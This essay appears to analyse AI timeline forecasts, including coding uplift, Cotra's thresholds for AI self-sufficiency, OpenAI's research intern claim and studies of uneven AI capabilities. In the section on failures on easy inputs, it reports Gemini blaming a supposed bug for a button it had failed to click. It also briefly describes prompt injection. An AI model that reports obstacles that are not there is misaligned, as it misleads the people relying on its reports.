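The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to double faster and faster, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady trend never reaches. But nobody knows how quickly the doublings will speed up. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa objected that changing this rate alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the rate, and thought that rough estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work would narrow the range of dates more. He objected to the use of time horizons rather than to early dates, since he found the model's conclusions fairly robust when he simplified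 it.

### Partial automation before the milestone

In the model, AI can speed up research long before the automated coder arrives. The model treats coding as many tasks of different difficulty, and combines the work of people and AI into a "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Higher uplift speeds up research, which brings the milestone closer. A forecast of the milestone therefore depends partly on the share of coding tasks AI can do.

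The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so it passes 100% at a definite date. The AI Futures Project argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean people always did some important coding tasks better, which it considers unrealistic. That is reasonable, but Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, and the forecast date depends on it. If effective compute grows steadily and the curve keeps the same steepness, getting from half of the tasks to all of them takes about 50% longer with a ceiling of 101% than with 105%, and about 20% less time with a ceiling of 110%.

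After the milestone is reached, people still choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, and the company still needs chips to run the experiments. In the model, skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, called research taste, is separate from the ability that defines the milestone, and a superhuman AI researcher needs both.

### What changed in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) moved their forecast dates earlier. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. In the simplified calculation above, the shorter doubling time moves the date 16 months earlier, while the lower requirement moves it only six months earlier.

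The August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, amounts to a reply to Kwa. It concedes that time horizon has "huge weaknesses" as a guide to the milestone, including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The forecasters now give the most weight to coding uplift. The simplest version of their method assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

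months left = D × log₂( (U − 1) / (u − 1) )

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which a company would have an automated coder, and D is the number of months the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimates of u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 give 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |
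| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |

The choice of threshold mattered a lot with time horizons, but here it makes only a few months' difference. The current uplift is a larger source of uncertainty. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an April survey, though they may have overestimated. By the autumn, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If 12 were the true coding uplift, the formula would leave only four months. But the same investigation found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising only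 1.9 times as fast as before, so the productivity figure is a poor guide to the company's overall progress.

The forecasters' third method uses revenue. A leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he supplied the guesses for all three, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be.

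As another check, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared events with AI 2027, a detailed scenario they had helped publish in April 2025. They first put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The forecasters' medians for the automated coder moved as follows:

| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August range, 10th to 90th percentile |
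|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

METR's November report on Anthropic then made even these dates look late. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November.

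The whole group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The November update focuses on the researcher, not the coder, but the August medians for the coder are clearly out of date, because AI that could replace every researcher would also have to write their code.

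| Method used in November | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable. It comes from a small and unusual set of simulations in a model that had just made a large error, and the forecasters couldn't establish why it went wrong. When they also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May, the date moved later. The evidence behind the 1.7 is uncertain too. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic also redacted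 much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat reported.

### Cotra's test: remove the people, then remove the AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests grading a whole sector by how much it still needs people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** if all the people left, AI could keep producing something, however slowly.
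- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase productivity.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because its machines would produce nothing without people, even though yields would probably fall by well over 90% without the machines. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person working with the best programs can only make them play worse.

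The invented figures below are for a research laboratory that produces 100 units a month with people and AI together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 60 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

At parity in this example, removing the people would still cut output by more than half, from 100 to 45. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point where firing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. That point lies between parity and supremacy.

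The AI Futures Project's milestones are similar to parity. The automated coder milestone compares AI with humans at software engineering, and the superhuman AI researcher milestone compares AI with the best human researchers at AI research.

Cotra applies her thresholds to two sectors. In AI research, she thought that teams of AI agents working without people would probably get stuck, with progress stopping within weeks. She wasn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents might eventually make some progress despite producing a lot of bad code. She expected adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. On that schedule, AI research would reach parity around 2030, about three years later than the AI Futures Project now expects its similar milestone. METR's findings about Anthropic, which Cotra's post doesn't use, are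 consistent with AI research being short of parity, since METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

AI production is much broader and includes the chips, the factories that make them, the machines in those factories, the power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Cotra expects it to follow once AI research has produced systems that learn physical skills from far less data, and once there are enough robots. She doesn't date these steps in the text, but in *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years an AI population could survive and grow without humans, which is close to production adequacy. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she calls this more likely than not within ten years.

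### Why removal tolerates jaggedness

If an AI is measured against a list of skills, a weakness in any of them counts even if it doesn't affect the work. For example, GPT-6 Astra often can't identify cell types on microscope slides, which lowers its score on a broad vision test. This wouldn't hurt an AI company that had to rely on Astra alone, because its research doesn't involve looking at cells. Such weaknesses don't affect the result of Cotra's test, so no one has to decide which skills belong on the list.

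It also gives AI credit for getting around a weakness. If a system has poor judgement about which experiments are promising but can run 50 of them cheaply, its output may stay high without people. An average of skill scores assumes a rate at which strengths make up for weaknesses, while removing people would show the actual rate.

A gap in an essential step affects the test's result much more. If AI could do everything in a laboratory except notice that a training run had gone wrong, and the work couldn't continue without that, output without people would soon fall to zero. The laboratory would then fail even adequacy, which is appropriate because it would still depend on people.

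The main difficulty is that nobody will run the test, because a company has no reason to send its researchers home just when AI might barely manage without them. Cotra accepts that we won't easily know when a sector first reaches adequacy. Taking AI away is easier, but METR's study of coding uplift shows that the results can still be biased if the people who depend on AI most refuse to take part.

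Several conditions must also be specified before two people could agree on the result. One is how long the removal lasts. Researchers who lost their AI tools tomorrow would be slow at first because they had organised their work around the tools, but they might recover after a few months. Parity could therefore hold for a one-week removal and fail for a one-year removal. Another condition is whether a company without staff can spend their salaries on more chips. The definition of output matters too. Cotra's earlier definition uses progress on benchmarks, and a laboratory of AI agents might keep raising those scores while neglecting research that no benchmark measures.

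### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

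Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less time than humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were also running more experiments each, though OpenAI notes that they had more chips. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

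The figure of 3.1 measures how long agents ran, including time spent on failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more relevant to the claim. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI put the success rate for tasks of that length at 35%. If more than half of those successes also needed help, agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks on their own. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different periods, and an intervention could be anything from a one-line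 correction to a new plan.

The interventions don't contradict the claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and real interns need help too. But they show how undemanding the definition is. It sets no success rate and no limit on a researcher's help, so a system could qualify by completing some tasks with frequent corrections. The finding about interventions also covers only tasks of up to a working day, while the definition mentions tasks of a few days. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and that probably favours work that is easy to check, where AI tends to do best.

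OpenAI also set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result. Fortune (2026) reported that it had met the goal "according to its own metrics". The announcement would be more informative if it gave the success rate without help at each task length. Readers could then apply their own threshold and compare the rates with next year's.

Under Cotra's test, an intern that works under direction doesn't show that AI research has reached adequacy. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If those people left, somebody or something else would have to do that work.

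### When a milestone is worth having

Task shares usually describe the years before full automation better than milestones do. When AI goes from doing a quarter of a company's coding to doing three quarters, the work changes a great deal, but the company still doesn't have an automated coder, so someone waiting for that milestone would miss the change. Task shares also show where AI's abilities are uneven. OpenAI found that agents wrote much of the research code but did almost none of the planning, a difference hidden by the word "intern".

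Thresholds are more useful when a few remaining human tasks hold up everything else. If a person spends one day of every ten-day research cycle deciding what to try next, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold until AI takes over that decision. A forecaster who wants to know when research could run without waiting for people therefore needs to predict when AI will take over the last such step. The same applies to Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which couldn't survive without humans if it still needed them for one vital repair.

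Even then, a graded measure can accompany the threshold. Cotra suggests asking how many people it would take to sustain a given population of AI systems, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow the AI's instructions. She thinks such weaker milestones will be more directly relevant to policy than full self-sufficiency.

An institution may also need a threshold because it has to make a single decision. A company that knows AI does 85% of its research still has to decide whether to start the next training run. If it has agreed beforehand on a level at which stronger safeguards apply, it has less room to argue against applying them later. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's report, the company seemed to have crossed it already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating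 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic has promised its own analysis, which could easily reach a different conclusion because METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. A useful threshold therefore has to include a rule for uncertain cases, such as applying the safeguards whenever the upper end of the range exceeds the threshold.

A threshold applied to one model can also shift work to others. In August, when early signs suggested that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, the company confined the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This was sensible if the danger came only from Astra, but a regulator trying to slow AI research as a whole would need a threshold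 that covered all of a company's models.

Milestones and task shares give the same forecast when the milestone is a particular task share and the last tasks follow the same trend as the earlier ones. Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's automation figures and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, a few months from the dates they got by extending the trend in research taste.

Forecasters who predict similar shares of automated tasks can still disagree by years about full automation if a few tasks lag far behind. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will do 90% of a company's coding tasks by the end of 2027. One expects it to do the rest by the end of 2028. The other thinks half of the remaining tasks depend on knowing what colleagues really want, and that AI won't manage those until 2032. For the end of 2028 they predict shares of 100% and 95%, a difference that a survey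 of the company's work might not detect, yet their dates for full automation are four years apart. Their dates for the automated coder depend on whether the company could manage without those last tasks, which can't be inferred from either share. If it could, it might prefer AI to its engineers by 2028 in both forecasts, but if every product needed those tasks, the second forecaster's date would be 2032.

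## Whether the profile is levelling out

If AI's weak abilities catch up with its strong ones, rival definitions of human-level AI will give similar dates again, which will remove much of the difficulty in dating milestones. People discussing whether this is happening often treat three separate questions as one: whether AI is improving in its weak areas, whether the gaps between its weak and strong areas are shrinking, and whether failures on easy inputs within one area are becoming rarer.

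A model can improve in its weak areas while its profile becomes more uneven. Suppose its score rises from 60% to 90% in programming and from 20% to 40% in spatial puzzles. The gap between the two has grown from 40 points to 50. The programming score also doesn't show whether the 10% of tasks the model still fails are the hardest ones, as with a good human programmer, or include tasks that a beginner could do.

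AI systems are improving in most of the weak areas that researchers test repeatedly, and very fast in some. There is little evidence that gaps between areas are closing in general, and hardly anyone has measured whether failures on easy inputs are becoming rarer.

### What causes the unevenness

One cause is that training works best when software can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. Toner credits this method with the rapid progress in mathematics and code. It is much harder to use for business strategy, because nobody knows for years whether a strategy was good. She also gives the example of planning a child's summer from camps with different dates, reviews and friends attending, which takes no great intellect but is hard to score automatically.

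If this is the main cause, the gap between checkable and uncheckable work should widen as long as developers concentrate on checkable rewards. Morris and colleagues also suspect that training on such rewards makes models more jagged, and suggest that more or different data earlier in training might make them smoother, but they didn't test either idea.

Another cause is missing context. A code base is already text, so a programmer can give it to the model. Managing Georgetown's research finances, by contrast, takes knowledge that is hard to put into a prompt. Better access to that knowledge would help more than better models. Progress would therefore vary between employers, and AI might soon do this job at a company that writes everything down but not at a university that doesn't.

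In some settings, people also try to make the AI fail. This rarely happens to a scientist's AI assistant, but customers and hackers may attack a system that is open to the web, and enemies may attack a military system. One common attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in material the AI will read. Scores on a fixed set of attacks could improve every year without real systems becoming much safer, because attackers adapt and can use better AI too.

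Physical work lags furthest behind. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index (cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Jobs that look purely cognitive can have a physical side too. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his instruments, finds that they don't quite work and builds new ones. A senior colleague could in principle advise him by video, which would count as a "cognitive" task, but Toner doubts that an AI could do this well without such a colleague's decades of hands-on experience. In some kinds of materials research, by contrast, machines can already mix compounds and measure the results. AI should therefore speed up some sciences years before others.

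These gaps would matter less if training in one area reliably improved the others. If models generalise weakly, developers have to work on each weakness separately, and any they don't work on will remain.

### How a small network becomes jagged

The causes of jagged competence are hard to trace in a large model because nobody knows exactly which steps the model needs to take. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore trained tiny neural networks, with about 40,000 parameters, on a game whose rules he knew completely.

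In each round, the network receives four weights placed in five slots as input. A high total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the chances of a low, medium or high total in slot 1 in the next round, and the network has to predict these chances.

On average the predictions were almost perfect, with an error less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But he also constructed sequences to test the network's memory, such as one high total followed by several middling ones. On the worst of these, the predictions were about as wrong as they would be if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

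In a later experiment, three networks misjudged 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards. More than 90% of these mistakes were on boards where the slot-1 total was close to a cutoff between low, middling and high, although such boards make up less than 4% of all possible boards. A person who can add would tell 13 from 12 as easily as from 5.

Tsiokos then used a simple statistical reader to test what the networks had learned about addition. He recovered the slot-1 total from a network's internal state on 97% to 98% of test boards, up from about a third or less before training. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the figure fell from around 30% to between 5% and 10%. The information may still have been there in a form this method couldn't detect. Even so, the networks mainly learned to add the column they needed, while a child who learns to add one column can add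 the others.

Training can also damage a skill that already works. Tsiokos gave each of three networks a component that added perfectly, then trained the networks only on prediction. After one training step, the three components got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right. The components stayed perfect when he kept the training from changing them, and a gentler training setting did far less damage.

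A lack of training examples is a common explanation of jaggedness, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because some changes helped without any new examples. Feeding a network's own totals directly into its prediction cut the number of misjudged boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. But adding more long sequences to the training data didn't get any of nine networks to meet all of Tsiokos's criteria.

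If large models learn in the same way, a better average score would be poor evidence that they have fully learned the simple skills behind it. Whether they do learn this way is very uncertain, because Tsiokos used only one kind of game, with three runs per condition, and left tests of larger systems to others.

### The MIT study of work tasks

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech ran the broadest study of how AI improves across different tasks. They started with the 18,786 tasks in the O*NET database. They used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples of them. The results, published in July 2026, cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

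People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave 60,845 ratings, without knowing that the answers came from AI. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all the models, 60% of the answers scored 7 or higher, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Mertens and colleagues asked whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave or a rising tide. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, while longer tasks become feasible only later. In a rising tide, success increases gradually on short and long tasks together.

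They found a rising tide, with success rates falling only gradually as tasks got longer. When a task took ten times as long, the success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to 53%. They calculate that the slope in METR's data is four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower the rate from 60% to 34%. The difference may arise because most of METR's tasks have one correct result, whereas a manager can accept many versions of a letter or a plan.

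The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study's equation gives similar gains at other lengths:

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate, May 2024 | Success rate, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% |

The equation assumes that newer models improve the odds of success equally for tasks of every length. When Mertens and colleagues let the improvement vary with task length, they found no significant difference between lengths.

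Because the curve is so flat, the same progress can look modest or spectacular depending on the measure. Success rates rose by eight to ten percentage points a year, but the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is because a slight rise in a nearly flat curve greatly increases the task length at which it crosses that rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the change in success rates.

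These near-parallel gains are across task lengths, not kinds of task. Success rates varied by kind, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The legal tasks took about twice as long on average, but based on the study's overall curve, that difference in length would explain only about two of the 19 percentage points. The legal figure is less certain than most because it comes from just 600 ratings.

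Both figures are averages over old and new models, so they don't show whether the gap is closing. In a supplementary comparison, newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in most groups of occupations, so the gaps between kinds of text-based work seem to have persisted while performance on nearly all of it improved.

Similar gains across tasks will eventually make success rates converge, because no rate can exceed 100%. If legal and repair tasks both kept improving at the best models' rate for five years, their success rates would reach about 89% and 95%, and the gap would shrink from 19 points to 6. Yet models would then fail legal tasks about twice as often as repair tasks, up from 1.6 times as often now. A ceiling on test scores can likewise lower the jaggedness index without any real levelling.

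Noise in the ratings could also make AI look more even than it is. If raters got one verdict in five wrong at random, true success rates of 90% and 50% would appear as 74% and 50%. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise matters much. They also calculate that people's estimates of task length would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain why their curve is so much flatter than METR's.

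A more serious limitation is that the sample leaves out physical work and tasks with missing context. GPT-4 screened out 37% of the O*NET tasks, including those that were mainly physical. Each remaining example had to contain all the necessary information and ask for an answer in text, which the models had to keep under 700 words. The "installation and repair" category therefore covers only the written side of those jobs. Physical work and missing context are both on Toner's list of obstacles, and the study can't show whether either is shrinking.

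Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, but call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens as warning that the success rates don't mean that the same share of tasks "can or should be automated today".

### Sudden gains on the ARC puzzles

Progress on the ARC puzzles has looked far more sudden. According to Margondai and colleagues, when ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, typically in about two minutes, while leading AI systems scored under 5%. The best commercial systems were still far behind people at the end of that year, but the best AI score rose from 3% to 95% in 16 months.

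The odds of success therefore rose about 600-fold. Over the same length of time, the MIT trend would raise the odds on a work task only 1.7-fold. The two periods overlap only partly, since the newest model in the MIT study dates from August 2025 and most of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came later.

ARC-AGI-3 is following a similar course. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% only a few months later.

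The underlying abilities may have improved less abruptly than the scores. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 70% to 99.5%, the chance of solving the puzzle rises from 3% to 95%. The makers of ARC also look for puzzles that current models fail, so scores on each new set start low and can rise a long way.

Still, the ARC results show that a glaring weakness can disappear in little more than a year. Other weaknesses have shrunk too. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but require looking things up and using tools. Margondai and colleagues report that AI agents have since improved substantially. Models have also become much better at tracing lines and somewhat better at reading clocks. These tasks all have answers that are easy to check, and a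 published test gives developers a reason to work on them. The results therefore provide little evidence about weaknesses that nobody has turned into a test.

Such gains will help level out the rest of the profile only if they carry over to tasks that developers didn't target. The ARC series suggests they do so only partly. The year AI reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2, Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, though partly because of the harness. Astra then did very well on ARC-AGI-3 but still couldn't reliably count coloured rings or tell where a cartoon fox was looking.

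### Whether one general ability explains the scores

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which might suggest that one general ability raises them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

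Other analyses found that one factor explains even more of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put its share at 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put it at 79% for recent leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported the highest figure, 90%, for 19 models on five older benchmarks. That is well above the 40% to 60% of the variation that psychologists typically attribute to general intelligence in people.

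Even in that last dataset, scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, though this figure may come from very few models. The number of factors also depends on the data and the method. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one.

The gaps between a model's abilities can grow even when there is a strong general factor. If three generations of a model score 20%, 50% and 80% on one test and 5%, 15% and 25% on another, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation. Yet the gap between the tests grows from 15 points to 55. A strong general factor means that a model that is better than others at one task is usually better at other tasks too, but not that it is equally good at all of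 them.

Much of the correlation may also come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks from the same category (0.79). But Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common.

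Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they improve many at once because customers want them all. A weakness that developers ignore would shrink in the deep world and persist in the contingent one.

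Epoch's second component gives some support to the contingent world. It separates models that are good at working through tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this evidently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch doesn't consider it strong evidence. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if general training were enough.

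*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale, but accepts that a single number can't fully describe a model. One model may be better than another at coding but worse at understanding images.

Epoch suggests testing an unusual ability that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contained. The counting questions in HumanSightBench come fairly close to such a test. None of the seven other models did better on them than Astra, as a general factor would predict, but Astra scored only 27.5%. It seems to have kept its standing relative to other models on counting, but not the high scores it gets on other tasks. This is weak evidence because of how Su and colleagues filtered the questions.

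### Equal growth and unequal levels

Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 METR analysis of nine domains, in which AI's time horizons, the length of task it could do, grew at broadly similar rates. This is good evidence that progress wasn't confined to software. But if every horizon doubles at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same.

Suppose AI's time horizon is 100 times as long in one domain as in another. The shorter horizon has to double about 6.6 times to reach the longer one's present length. That takes nearly four years if each doubling takes seven months, METR's estimate for the period since 2019, and a little over two years if each takes four months. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the longer one will still be 100 times as long by then.

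Faster progress can bring the dates of rival milestones closer together without making AI any less jagged. Someone who requires a one-day horizon in both domains would wait four years after the first domain reaches it if progress is slower, and two years if it is faster. This delay matters more for dating a milestone than the size of the gap at any one time. The calculation assumes that horizons in both domains keep growing equally fast, which is doubtful for work that needs robots or produces answers nobody can check.

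### Failures on easy inputs

AI can improve in an area on average and still make baffling mistakes there. Toner describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini ran an online shop and sold some merchandise. It then wrote a blog post complaining that bugs had made the "publish" button unresponsive. An editor added a note explaining that the button worked but Gemini had been unable to click it properly.

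Researchers would have to test successive models on the same inputs, chosen because people find them easy, to find out whether such failures are becoming rarer. The MIT study's shortest tasks are a rough substitute. According to the study's equation, the best models' failure rate on five-minute tasks fell from 31% to 21% in 15 months. But a five-minute task isn't necessarily easy, since a lawyer's quick answer may depend on years of training.

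There is also some evidence that stronger models are more erratic. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. The models that produced the most ideas on average also varied the most from one question to the next. They also varied across fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but worse in nanoscience, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best in neuroscience but weaker in fundamental physics.

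The wider spread may be a product of the scoring. A model's list ended at the first idea that was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. If every idea had the same chance of ending the list, the standard deviation of a model's list lengths would roughly equal their average. It would be about 5 for a model that averaged 5 ideas and about 30 for one that averaged 30, even if all the questions were equally difficult for each model. The study also uses models from around early 2025, and a short list of ideas isn't a failure at an easy task.

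Mathur and colleagues found that combining different models reduced the unevenness. The combinations produced many more ideas than any single model, partly because the models had different strengths. A product that sends each request to the most suitable model could therefore perform more evenly than any of the models it uses. This wouldn't help with weaknesses that all the models share, such as counting in HumanSightBench.

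The available data show only that particular failures on easy inputs often disappear once people draw attention to them, and that overall failure rates are falling on many tasks. Nobody has shown that the remaining failures are shifting towards tasks people find hard. Tsiokos's networks show that a very low average error doesn't guarantee such a shift.

### Whether automated research would fill the gaps

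Toner expects AI to remain jagged, as do Morris and colleagues. Toner argues that the causes of jaggedness differ and have no common remedy. Better training rewards won't supply a university's unwritten rules, and neither the rewards nor the rules will stop an attacker or build a robot. She thinks AI could eventually outperform people at most or all things and cause great disruption along the way, but that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will shape what happens. Morris and colleagues write that the frontier "is, and will likely remain, jagged". They regard unevenness as built into current designs and training methods, although these can change.

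The opposing view is that AI will soon do AI research and can then work on its remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues acknowledge a version of this view, in which a sufficiently advanced system teaches itself until it has no relative weaknesses left.

The case for this view is strongest if we live in Epoch's contingent world, because cheap research labour would then remove the main obstacle. Weak generalisation would hardly matter if developers had enough labour to train AI for everything. Suppose AI has 200 weak areas, and each needs five researcher-years of work on tests, data and training. A team of 100 people would need ten years to fix them all. If AI did the work of another 900 researchers, it would take one year.

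But extra researchers can't speed up every step. If some of the 200 areas require three years of data from robots in real homes, those areas will still take three years. An AI office assistant can't learn an employer's unwritten rules until the employer gives it access. In hostile settings, the attackers may use automated research too.

Levelling out is hardest to judge for work without checkable answers. To improve at such work, an automated researcher needs a way to tell good work from bad. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were still weak at judging arguments and designing tests of AI, the skills they would need to find and fix this weakness. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is mostly limited to well-specified tasks, as METR warned it might be, automated research would at first widen the gap between models' performance on checkable and uncheckable work.

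That could change quickly if models can learn to judge research from human examples. METR could look for this by repeating its November tests on later models. If AI research is starting to fill the gaps, scores for judging arguments and designing tests should rise at least as fast as scores for programming.
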